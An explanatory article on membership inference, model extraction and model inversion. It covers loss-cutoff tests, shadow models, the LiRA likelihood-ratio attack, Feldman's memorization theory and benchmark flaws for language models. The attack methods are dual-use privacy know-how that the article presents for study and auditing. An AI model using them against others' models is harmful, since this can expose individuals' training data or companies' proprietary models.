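# Membership inference, model extraction and model inversion: querying trained neural networks, as attack and as measurement

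## What can one learn by querying a trained network?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of what the photograph shows. A training procedure uses a large collection of examples to set the network's internal numbers, called weights, which then stay fixed when people use the network. Membership inference, model extraction and model inversion are ways to learn about a network or its training examples by giving it inputs and examining its outputs. Computer scientists have studied them mostly as attacks on privacy and trade secrets, but an auditor or a copyright holder can send the same queries.

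In membership inference, the questioner holds one record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether the network was trained on it. The answer is yes or no, usually with a score. In model extraction, the questioner wants the network itself, either as its original weights or as a new network that returns the same outputs on most inputs. In model inversion, the questioner works back from the network's outputs or weights to an input, such as a face reconstructed from the name that a face-recognition network attaches to it.

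### Loss, overfitting and memorization

Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, write a network as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ the weights and y the output. The training set is a list of m examples, each an input x_i with its correct answer y_i. The loss is a number for how wrong the network is on one example. For a classifier that returns probabilities, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. If a photograph shows a wren and the network gives "wren" a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02. At 0.40 it is 0.92, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training searches for the weights that make the average loss small:

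J(θ) = (1/m) Σ l(f(x_i; θ), y_i)

The training loss is summed only over the training examples, but the people who build the network care about how it handles new photographs. A network has overfitted when its loss on training examples is well below its loss on fresh examples from the same source. Someone querying the network can exploit that gap. If one wren photograph gets a loss of 0.02 and similar ones get 0.92, it is reasonable to suspect that the first was in the training set.

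Overfitting is measured as an average over a whole dataset, while memorization is the encoding of a particular training example beyond the general pattern it belongs to. A language model that correctly completes a sentence about the capital of France has learned something that thousands of documents repeat. If it completes a private person's phone number that appeared on only one web page, it has memorized the number. A network can have almost no average gap between training and test performance and still have memorized a few unusual records. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, found that overfitting was a common cause of leakage but not the only one, and that different types of model leaked different amounts even when overfitted to the same degree. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine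 learning, cites a result by Vitaly Feldman that a learner must memorize some training labels to get close to the best possible accuracy, so memorization is not simply a result of careless training.

A model can reveal something about a person without leaking that person's record. If a medical model has learned a correlation between a visible trait and a disease, anyone can use it to make a guess about a stranger with that trait, even if the stranger's record was not in the training set. Shokri and colleagues argue that no useful model can avoid this, so they count as a leak only what a model reveals about members of the training set beyond what it reveals about anyone from the same population. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes what a training procedure outputs, makes the same distinction.

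### What the questioner gets to see

How much a query yields depends heavily on the access level. Here is the wren photograph again, put to the same network three times.

| Access level | What comes back |
|---|---|
| Label only | "wren" |
| Probabilities or log-probabilities | wren 0.98, robin 0.015, sparrow 0.005; as logarithms, −0.02, −4.20, −5.30 |
| Weights | the same probabilities, every intermediate value computed on the way to them (the activations), and the direction in which each weight would have to move to lower the loss (the gradient) |

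Withholding the probabilities weakens a membership test but doesn't stop it. The label "wren" alone doesn't show whether the network gave it a probability of 0.98 or 0.40, and the test uses that difference. When Shokri and colleagues attacked a network that sorted shoppers by their purchases, they were right 92% of the time with all the probabilities and 66% with only the label, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On hospital stays, the drop was smaller, from 83% to 73%.

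A language model generates text one token at a time, and its log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to each token. The provider decides whether customers can see them, and access can depend on small settings. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that those models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed format. In another thread on the forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

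The literature mostly describes access as black-, grey- or white-box, but papers define these terms differently, so it is safer to state what the questioner can see. Shokri and colleagues call their setting black-box although they receive every probability, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access to log-probabilities as grey-box. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, so someone who downloads a model's weights without knowing what it was trained on is a grey-box attacker under NIST's definition but has white-box access under Charnock and colleagues'. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, grey-box access means access to server logs and system prompts.

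According to that last paper, a model's owner typically has the weights, a company that deploys someone else's model has the logs, and an outside regulator has only inputs and outputs. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes query-only access as typical of current third-party evaluations. Companies have a reason to limit access, because the access that would make an audit better would also help someone extract the model. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can be enough to work out details such as a model's size. As a result, the people with the best public reason to query a model often get the least information from it.

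### Names that mislead

"Model inversion" is the most ambiguous of these terms because it covers several different tasks, so a claim that someone "inverted" a model is unclear unless it states what they recovered. Shokri and colleagues distinguish two of these tasks. One is to infer a hidden feature of a patient, such as a genetic variant, from the model's output for that patient, such as a recommended drug dose. The other is to construct an artificial input that makes a classifier report a chosen class as strongly as possible, which yields something like an average of the class. Neither procedure recovers an actual training record or determines whether a particular person's record was in the training set. In the drug-dose case, inversion was only 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Other researchers have since recovered real training examples from a network's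 weights, and NIST discusses these and the class averages under the same heading, data reconstruction.

Training-data extraction means getting a generative model, one that produces text or images, to output passages of its training data. Model extraction means recovering the model itself. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts the field by direction. Training-data extraction, membership inference and model inversion lead from a model to data, while model extraction leads from a model to another model. The methods can also be combined. For example, someone who has prompted a language model to output thousands of passages can use a membership test to work out which ones are real training text.

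Membership inference is also easy to confuse with the "membership query" of learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from examples. In a membership query, the learner asks whether an item belongs to the category it is trying to identify. For a classifier, this is an ordinary request for a label (is this a wren?) and has nothing to do with the training set. If anything, membership queries are closer to model extraction, where the questioner collects labels to rebuild the function.

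### How often a membership test is wrong

A membership test gives a record a score and classifies it as a member of the training set if the score is above a chosen cutoff. For example, if a strict cutoff flags 300 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members, the true-positive rate is 30% and the false-positive rate is 1%. A looser cutoff raises both rates. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all cutoffs. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

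AUC can hide a successful attack on a small group of members. Suppose a test gives 30 of the 1,000 members scores that no non-member reaches, and does no better than chance on the other 970. Its AUC is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.515, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, even though it can identify those 30 people without error. The true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate reveals this success.

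Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high when few records are members. In a set of 100,000 records with 1,000 members, a test that detects 30% of members at that rate flags 300 members and 990 non-members, so fewer than one in four flagged records is a member.

### A police tool that became a privacy threat

NIST credits the first membership inference attack to Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*. The paper addressed a problem in forensics, where many people can leave DNA on the same surface and examiners had struggled to detect anyone who contributed less than about a tenth of the sample.

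The method uses SNPs, single positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. Everyone carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant, so a person's own frequency for it, Y, is 0, 0.5 or 1. Let M be the variant's frequency in the mixture and Pop its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. At each position one computes

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

which is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference. Say the person has two copies (Y = 1), the reference frequency is 0.30 and the mixture's is 0.31. Then D = 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01, and on its own that means nothing. But the test adds up the evidence over s positions:

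T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

With 500,000 positions, √s is about 707, so an average shift of one-hundredth of a standard deviation gives a T of about 7. If the positions varied independently, a T that large would almost never arise by chance.

Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from known people and ran the test. In mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor, including some who supplied around 0.2% of the DNA, with no false positives. In two-person mixtures, the test also flagged relatives of the contributors, so a parent's profile could reveal that their child's DNA was in the mixture.

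The error-free result may overstate the method's accuracy. The test included only 86 people, which left roughly forty outside each mixture, and zero errors among forty people is compatible with a true error rate of several percent. According to the paper, the reference population consisted of the people who were not in the mixture, so these outsiders were compared partly with themselves. That lowers their scores and makes a false alarm less likely than it would be for someone in neither the mixture nor the reference population.

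The paper came out on 29 August 2008. That day the lead institute, TGen (2008), presented it as help for the police, and the paper's senior author, David Craig, called it "a potentially revolutionary advance in the field of forensics". It mattered to medical geneticists for a different reason. Studies that search for disease genes compare variant frequencies in patients and in healthy people, and geneticists had been publishing those pooled frequencies on the assumption that nobody could identify an individual from them. Craig and his colleagues warned in the paper that this assumption was false. Anyone who finds a person's profile in the patient group learns that person's diagnosis.

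Open Access News (2008) reported that Craig had alerted the US National Institutes of Health before publication. According to a fact sheet by NIH (2008), the agency removed pooled results from the public part of its databases on 25 August, four days before the paper appeared, and made researchers apply for access. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts also withdrew theirs. The same fact sheet acknowledged that anyone trying to identify a participant would first need a profile of at least 10,000 SNPs from that person, and that the agency knew of no misuse. Brad Malin, who works on genetic privacy at Vanderbilt University, warned in American Scientist's *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back* that the restriction would hinder ordinary researchers looking for correlations. In 2018 the agency reversed the restriction. NIH's *Access to Genomic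 Summary Results* explains that it still knew of no one matched to a study this way outside research designed to show it could happen, and that it would keep extra protection for sensitive cases such as isolated populations or stigmatizing traits.

T has the same value whoever computes it, so whether the test is a measurement or an attack depends on whether the person running it has a right to the answer. A crime laboratory with legal authority to test a suspect is taking a measurement, and so is a research group that uses the test to spot a participant enrolled in two studies, a use that Homer and colleagues proposed. An employer who obtains a job applicant's profile and runs it against a disease study is mounting an attack. Neural networks raise the same issue. Rigaki and Garcia point out that a test which exposes a patient could also help someone show that a company had trained on their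 data without consent.

Shokri and colleagues regarded their question about trained models as essentially the same as the one about DNA pools, with a model's predictions in place of published frequencies. The reference population also has a counterpart. To judge whether a loss of 0.02 on the wren photograph is suspicious, one needs to know the loss the photograph would get from a similar network trained without it.

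## How does one test whether a record was in the training set?

Researchers score membership tests with a game between a challenger, who knows the training set, and a questioner, who does not. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set it up like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set of n records from some population and trains a network on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a random record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population.
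3. The questioner receives the record and may query the network. The questioner also knows n and what the population looks like.
4. The questioner guesses heads or tails.

Someone who guesses without looking at the network will be right half the time, so Yeom and colleagues define the questioner's advantage as 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1, which equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A questioner who guesses right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

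Members and non-members have to come from the same population. If the training photographs were all of British wrens and the fresh ones all of Canadian wrens, a questioner could tell them apart by the trees in the background, and the score would not measure anything about the network. The fair coin, however, makes half of all the records members, which is rarely true outside the game.

### A cutoff on the loss

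Yeom and colleagues proposed a test that takes one query. The tester computes the network's loss on the record and concludes that it was in the training set if the loss is below the network's average training loss, which developers often publish.

An even cruder test calls a record a member whenever the network labels it correctly. It needs only the predicted label from the network. The test flags members at a rate equal to the training accuracy and non-members at a rate equal to the test accuracy, so its advantage is the gap between the two. If a network labels 100% of its training images and 92% of new ones correctly, the advantage is 0.08, which means 54% of guesses are correct when half the records are members.

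Yeom and colleagues tried the loss cutoff on small networks trained on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten categories) and CIFAR-100 (the same number in a hundred categories). It flagged over 99% of members each time. Its precision, the share of flagged records that were members, was 50.5% on MNIST, 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. The MNIST networks had barely overfitted, so the test was useless on them. Even the CIFAR-10 precision implies that the test flagged about 44% of non-members.

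### Reference models

Shokri and colleagues had already published a more laborious method. The questioner trains imitations of the target, known as shadow models or reference models. The questioner chose their training data, so the right answer is known for every record. The method then goes as follows:

1. Query each reference model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records.
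2. Mark each set of output probabilities "in" or "out".
3. Train a classifier, one for each category, to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.
4. Give that classifier the target's output for the record in question.

The imitations need training data resembling the target's. Shokri and colleagues used real records from the same population, or artificial ones built from population statistics, such as how often shoppers buy each product. They could also generate records by querying the target, starting from a random record, changing a few features at a time and keeping the changes that raised the target's probability for a chosen category.

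The attack worked on commercial services whose inner workings were hidden, because the attacker could train the imitation models on the same service. For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the median precision across categories was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's. When the imitation models were trained only on synthetic data, the attack on Google's models still reached 90%.

The method had a precision of 72–74% on CIFAR-10 and over 99% on CIFAR-100, somewhat better than the loss cutoff, but it required 100 reference models. The largest target networks classified only 60% of fresh CIFAR-10 images and 20% of fresh CIFAR-100 images correctly. They had overfitted badly, and almost any membership test does well on such networks.

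Both tests also apply the same standard to very different records. Any decent network has a low loss on a clear photograph of a wren on a branch, whether or not the photograph was in the training set, but probably not on a photograph of a wren half hidden by ivy.

### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set a separate standard for each record. Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, compares two explanations of the target's output: that the target trained on this record, and that it did not. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that for any fixed false-positive rate the best test is a cutoff on the ratio of the probabilities of the evidence under the two explanations. Nobody can calculate that ratio exactly for a neural network, so LiRA estimates it from reference models:

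1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection, so that about half of them include any given record. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for CIFAR-10, at about six minutes each. One set of models serves for every record in the collection.
2. Ask each reference model for p, the probability it gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)). The raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the φ values roughly follow a bell curve.
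3. Fit two Gaussians (bell curves), one to the φ values from models trained with the record and one to the values from models trained without it. This takes two means and two variances.
4. Query the target, compute its φ, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve:

   Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

5. Call the record a member if Λ exceeds a cutoff, chosen so that only a set share of non-members, such as one in a thousand, would exceed it.

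The 128 models trained without a record are too few to directly measure outcomes that occur one time in a thousand, so the fitted Gaussian curves extend the estimate into that range.

If the target model gives each of the two wren photographs a probability of 0.98, the loss test cannot separate them.

| | Wren on a branch | Wren half hidden by ivy |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability for "wren" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
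| Loss | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| φ = log(0.98/0.02) | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Models trained with the photograph: mean φ, standard deviation | 4.1, 0.8 | 3.5, 1.0 |
| Models trained without it: mean φ, standard deviation | 3.7, 0.8 | −0.4, 1.2 |
| Height of the "with" curve at 3.89 | 0.482 | 0.370 |
| Height of the "without" curve at 3.89 | 0.485 | 0.00056 |
| Λ | 0.99 | about 660 |

The first photograph gives no evidence either way. Networks not trained on the second typically give "wren" a probability of about 0.40, so 0.98 would be very unusual for a non-member.

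In the full method, half of the reference models must be trained on the record, so the questioner has to train new ones for each new record. Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version that uses only models trained without the record, which the questioner can prepare in advance. It estimates how often a non-member would get a φ at least as high as the target's. In the invented example, that is about 41% of the time for the wren on the branch and 0.02% for the one in the ivy. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the offline version identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full one.

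### What average accuracy hides

Carlini and colleagues compared the tests on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 92% of unseen images correctly. They trained it on 25,000 images with the usual precautions against overfitting and held out another 25,000 as non-members.

| Test | Correct guesses | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | Members caught at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss cutoff (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
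| Reference models and a classifier (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA flags about 2,100 members along with 25 non-members, while the loss cutoff flags no members. LiRA's accuracy is only slightly higher than the loss cutoff's.

The loss test's 59.4% accuracy comes mainly from identifying non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test is most confident that it has found members, Carlini and colleagues found that only 48% were members. Most of these were easy images. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. A high loss is therefore good evidence that a record was absent, but a low loss alone is weak evidence that it was present. A less accurate test can also be better at identifying members. An older test that makes confident guesses only about the most unusual tenth of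 the images was right just 53.5% of the time, yet it caught 2.2% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

The loss cutoff alone identified 0% of the training records. Judging each record against its own reference models raised that to 1.7%. Adding the φ conversion and the fitted Gaussians raised it to 5.6%, and also querying flipped and shifted copies of each image, like those used in training, raised it to 8.4%.

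The attack also works when the person running it knows less about the target. It was equally effective when the reference models shared no training images with the target. Guessing the wrong network design made little difference, and against one publicly available network the share of members identified fell from 5% to 4%. The attack was weaker when the reference images came from a different source than the target's. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it identified 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100 but only 1.4% on a small language model. Language models have proved much harder to test.

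### Why training leaves a trace

Overfitting partly explains why membership inference works. But when Carlini and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks in different ways, some with identical gaps between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in how many members LiRA identified.

Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training library that adds a few scrambled inputs for every real record, with labels computed from a secret key. Anyone who has the key can check whether a record was in the training set by querying its scrambled versions. The resulting image networks lost between 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points of accuracy and revealed the membership of nearly every record. The digit networks did so with almost no overfitting. This proves that a network can generalize well and still leak membership, though in this case the leak was built in deliberately.

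Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why honest training leaks too. For a training procedure A, a dataset S and a record i, Feldman defines the memorization of the record's label as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[correct on record i after training on S] − Pr[correct on record i after training on S without it]

If networks trained with the ivy photograph label it correctly 95% of the time and networks trained without it 40% of the time, its memorization is 0.55. The average memorization over the training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, so a large gap means the network has memorized many labels.

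Feldman's argument starts from the fact that a category such as "wren" contains a few common kinds of picture and many rare ones, such as wrens in snow or wrens behind ivy. This pattern is known as a long tail. In a dataset of n pictures, many kinds will appear exactly once. Suppose the network can't reliably label a kind until it has trained on an example. Memorizing a single example then helps with future pictures if its kind makes up about one in n of all pictures, but is useless if the picture is an outlier that will never recur. A training procedure can't tell these cases apart from one example, so it can only get close to the lowest possible error by memorizing both. The same goes for a wrongly labelled picture that is the only one of its kind. If the training set has many pictures of that kind, the right label can be learned from the others, and memorizing the wrong one does harm.

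Feldman also calculated how much error a learner adds by not memorizing rare examples. In a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the examples will be the only ones of their kind. Each of these that the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common categories, a learner that memorizes none of these examples does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15%.

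This theorem describes an idealized setting, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested it on real networks. Measuring memorization directly would require retraining many times for every record, so they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% subset of the data (2,000 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 4,000 for CIFAR-100). For each record, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. LiRA makes the same comparison with its reference models, so measuring memorization and detecting members take nearly the same experiment.

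About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest, but if the memorized images were just noise, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

The theory predicts that some memorized training images will each help a model classify one or a few particular test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images in ImageNet. The pairs covered 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended strongly on just one training image. In CIFAR-100, removing the training images in such pairs lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% overall, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the test images they helped.

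Some of this is an accident of how people assembled the datasets. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or shots from the same photo session, and CIFAR-100 is full of near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those were visually similar pictures from different sources. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) presents the first test of the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts it as further support but cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

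Carlini and colleagues found that rare records are easier to detect. They added 1,000 outside images to CIFAR-10's training set and measured the distance between the "with" and "without" curves for each one. The distance was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, larger for similar images from another collection, and largest for images with random labels. People with unusual records are therefore likely to be the most exposed to a membership test. According to Feldman and Zhang, a network also loses the most accuracy for these people when its developers limit memorization.

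### How reliable is a positive call?

The LiRA results above come from tests with two advantages that an outsider lacks. Half the records were members, and Carlini and colleagues picked the cutoffs using the target's own scores on records whose membership they knew. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) removed both advantages and also attacked better-trained networks.

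The first comparison was between three ways of training CIFAR-10 networks. One set of networks followed the original recipe. A second used stronger regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images. A third added transfer learning, in which training starts from a network that has already learned from a larger collection. The share of members that LiRA caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7% to 0.5%, while test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% to 97.0%.

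They then set the cutoffs as an outsider would have to, from the reference models alone, and calculated precision for populations in which 10% or 1% of the records are members. These are the averages for CIFAR-10:

| Training recipe | Strict cutoff, 10% members | Strict cutoff, 1% members | Looser cutoff, 10% members | Looser cutoff, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5% | 94.7% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
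| Stronger regularization | 90.9% | 66.5% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Regularization and transfer learning | 70.8% | 49.1% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

The strict cutoff is set for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and the looser one for 0.1%. Against the regularized networks, the strict cutoff identifies only about 0.2% of members, or roughly 56 of 25,000. If 1% of the population are members, a third of the records it flags are false positives.

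Some of the decline occurs because members are rare, which would affect any test. The rest comes from cutoffs that don't transfer. With regularized networks, the strict cutoff produced an average false-positive rate of 0.033%, over thirty times what was intended, and the rate varied widely from one target to the next. An outsider could not tell whether a given target had a high false-positive rate.

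*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) helps explain the weakening by deriving limits on what an attack like LiRA can achieve. These limits are lower when the network's predictions are more uncertain and when it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Ordinary training tends to make a network overconfident on its training examples, and LiRA measures that excess confidence.

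I think these findings are compatible with Feldman's claim that limiting memorization lowers accuracy, because his definition concerns whether the network gets a label right, while LiRA uses the probability the network assigns to that label. The regularized CIFAR-10 networks still labelled 98.8% of their training images correctly, but with less confidence. Their average training loss was about 0.135 instead of 0.003, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.87 instead of 0.997. Transfer learning also exposes the network to rare kinds of examples in other data, so memorizing the ones in the new training set matters less for accuracy.

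Carlini and colleagues had found that more accurate networks leaked more, which seems to contradict the newer results. The relationship depends on what makes a network more accurate. In their experiments, larger networks were easier to attack, and networks trained on more heavily distorted images were harder to attack.

Jebreel and colleagues also tested whether LiRA flags the same records each time by repeating the whole procedure 12 times with identical settings but different random seeds. At the strict cutoff, any two runs agreed on about half of the images that either had flagged. Of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one run, only 367, or 7.6%, were flagged in all 12. Requiring all 12 runs to agree is a harsh standard, but agreement of one half between two runs is already poor for identifying individual records. The ranking of images by vulnerability was steadier, with a correlation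 of about 0.83 between runs. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the most vulnerable 1% stayed within the top 6%. LiRA is therefore more reliable for finding which kinds of record are most at risk than for proving that a particular record was in the training set.

This instability arises when someone retrains the network, and as Jebreel and colleagues point out, it doesn't make any one deployed network safe. A hospital's network can leak a record even if a retrained copy would have hidden it. Their experiments also covered only small and medium-sized classifiers, three for images and one for shopping records. The method's training time matters more for larger models. Training 256 reference models for CIFAR-10 took about 29 hours, compared with seven minutes for a single target, and that ratio stays the same whatever the size of the target.

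## Does the membership test work on large language models?

Reference models are far too expensive to train for a large language model. *SoK*, a review of membership tests on language models (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Using 128 reference models to test whether one blog post was in the training data would mean repeating that training 128 times.

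Membership inference is also difficult because developers usually train a language model for only about one epoch (one pass through the training set), so most passages have a single chance to affect the weights. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, point out that earlier studies reporting success had trained their models for more than ten epochs. Text also repeats far more than photographs do, which blurs the difference between members and non-members. When Duan and colleagues took Wikipedia articles held out of a training set, they found on average 32.5% of each article's seven-word sequences in the training data anyway. For code from GitHub, the figure was 76.9%.

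### Tests that need no reference model

Most researchers have therefore used tests that query only the target model and start from its loss on each token. Suppose a model reads "a wren nested in the teapot" and gives the six words (counting each as one token) probabilities of 0.30, 0.01, 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.002. The losses are 1.2, 4.6, 1.6, 0.2, 0.7 and 6.2, which average 2.4.

- The loss test calls a passage a member if this average is low. It has the same weakness as with photographs, because a cliché gets a low loss from any model.
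- The compression test divides the loss by the passage's size after zlib, a standard compression program, has shrunk it. Repetitive text has a low loss but also a small compressed size, so the ratio stays ordinary.
- Min-K% averages only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. With K at 33, that means "wren" and "teapot", which average 5.4. If training on the sentence raised "teapot" from 0.002 to 0.02, the plain average would fall by 0.4 and the Min-K% score by 1.2.
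- The neighbourhood test swaps a few words for similar ones and checks whether the original has an unusually low loss compared with the altered versions.

Duan and colleagues ran all four on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights. Its developers had trained it on a public text collection called the Pile. They added a fifth test, which subtracts the passage's loss under one other public language model as a cheap substitute for reference models. The Pile has a held-out portion, so members and non-members could come from the same source. These are the AUCs for the largest model on Wikipedia articles:

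| Test | Non-members held out from the same source | Non-members written from August 2023 on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| One other model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

On a fair comparison, the tests perform close to chance. Across seven kinds of text, no test reached 0.6 except on code. For the right-hand column, Duan and colleagues kept the same model and members but replaced the non-members with articles written more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. Every test scored higher. New articles contain new names, events and topics, which raise the loss whether or not the model leaks anything about its training data.

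They also found that the tests are surprisingly sensitive to exact wording. After they replaced one random token in each training passage, the loss test no longer flagged any of the altered passages, even though these still contained almost all the private information.

### Benchmarks that a word counter can solve

Most commercial developers disclose neither their training data nor a held-out portion, so researchers testing these models built benchmarks afterwards by making informed guesses about which texts had been used for training. They counted text from popular sources as members if it predated the model and as non-members if it appeared after the model's training data ended. WikiMIA, the best known of these benchmarks, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and from 2023 onwards. Meeus and colleagues identified at least ten new tests whose inventors had evaluated them on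 such data.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight such benchmarks with classifiers that never queried a model. The crudest extracts every date from a Wikipedia passage and calls it a member if the latest is before 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 52.3% of WikiMIA's members, against 43.2% for the best published test with access to the model. A classifier based on word counts did better still. It or something similar won on all eight benchmarks, including these five:

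| Benchmark | Measure | Best test that queried the model | Classifier that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

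The last benchmark had a gap of only one month, which was meant to remove the date problem. But OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and papers from that March were about 25 times as likely to contain its name.

Meeus and colleagues independently got an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA from word counts, mostly counts of years. Such differences between members and non-members are hard to remove, as the Gutenberg benchmark shows. Its designers had matched the books by original publication date, but the site had changed the standard text at the start and end of each file. When Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of every book, word counts still gave an AUC of 0.89, partly because the books that went online later contained fewer old spellings and racial slurs.

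These results don't prove that the tests fail, since a test could respond both to a text's age and to its presence in the training data. A score on these benchmarks can't separate the two effects. Meeus and colleagues therefore tried several tests, including five of the newest, on the Pile's random split, where word counts are useless, and found that the tests did no better than chance.

Researchers still use the old benchmarks. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a model the opening of a document, sample several continuations and measure how much of the real continuation the samples reproduce. The method needs only generated text, so it works on closed models. They tested it partly on WikiMIA and BookMIA, acknowledging the date problem and explaining that closed models leave few alternatives. They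 also built a harder benchmark from old and revised versions of the same Wikipedia articles, which removes most differences in topic but not the difference in age. Their finding that newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o are harder to test depends on benchmarks like these.

### The strong test, at a thousand times the scale

The near-chance results on fair benchmarks could mean that the tests that use little compute are too crude, or that one pass through a huge training set leaves almost nothing to detect. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA, which takes much more compute, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models of the GPT-2 design, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on C4, a public collection of web text. As in the original LiRA experiments, each model trained on a random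 half of a larger pool of documents. The largest pool held 100 million documents, roughly a thousand times as many as in earlier studies. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models, and doubling that number barely improved the results.

They first trained as developers commonly do, for one epoch, with 20 training tokens per weight:

| Weights (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
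| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues scaled the training set with the model, so they expected the AUC to stay roughly constant. Instead it rose and fell as the models grew, and they offer only tentative explanations. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents, the AUC increased steadily with model size.

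Training on the same text repeatedly made the test more successful. Over ten epochs, the AUC for a 140-million-weight model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. A 44-million-weight model trained twice on half the data had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it, although both processed the same amount of text. The second pass helped mostly at loose cutoffs and did not help at very low false-positive rates.

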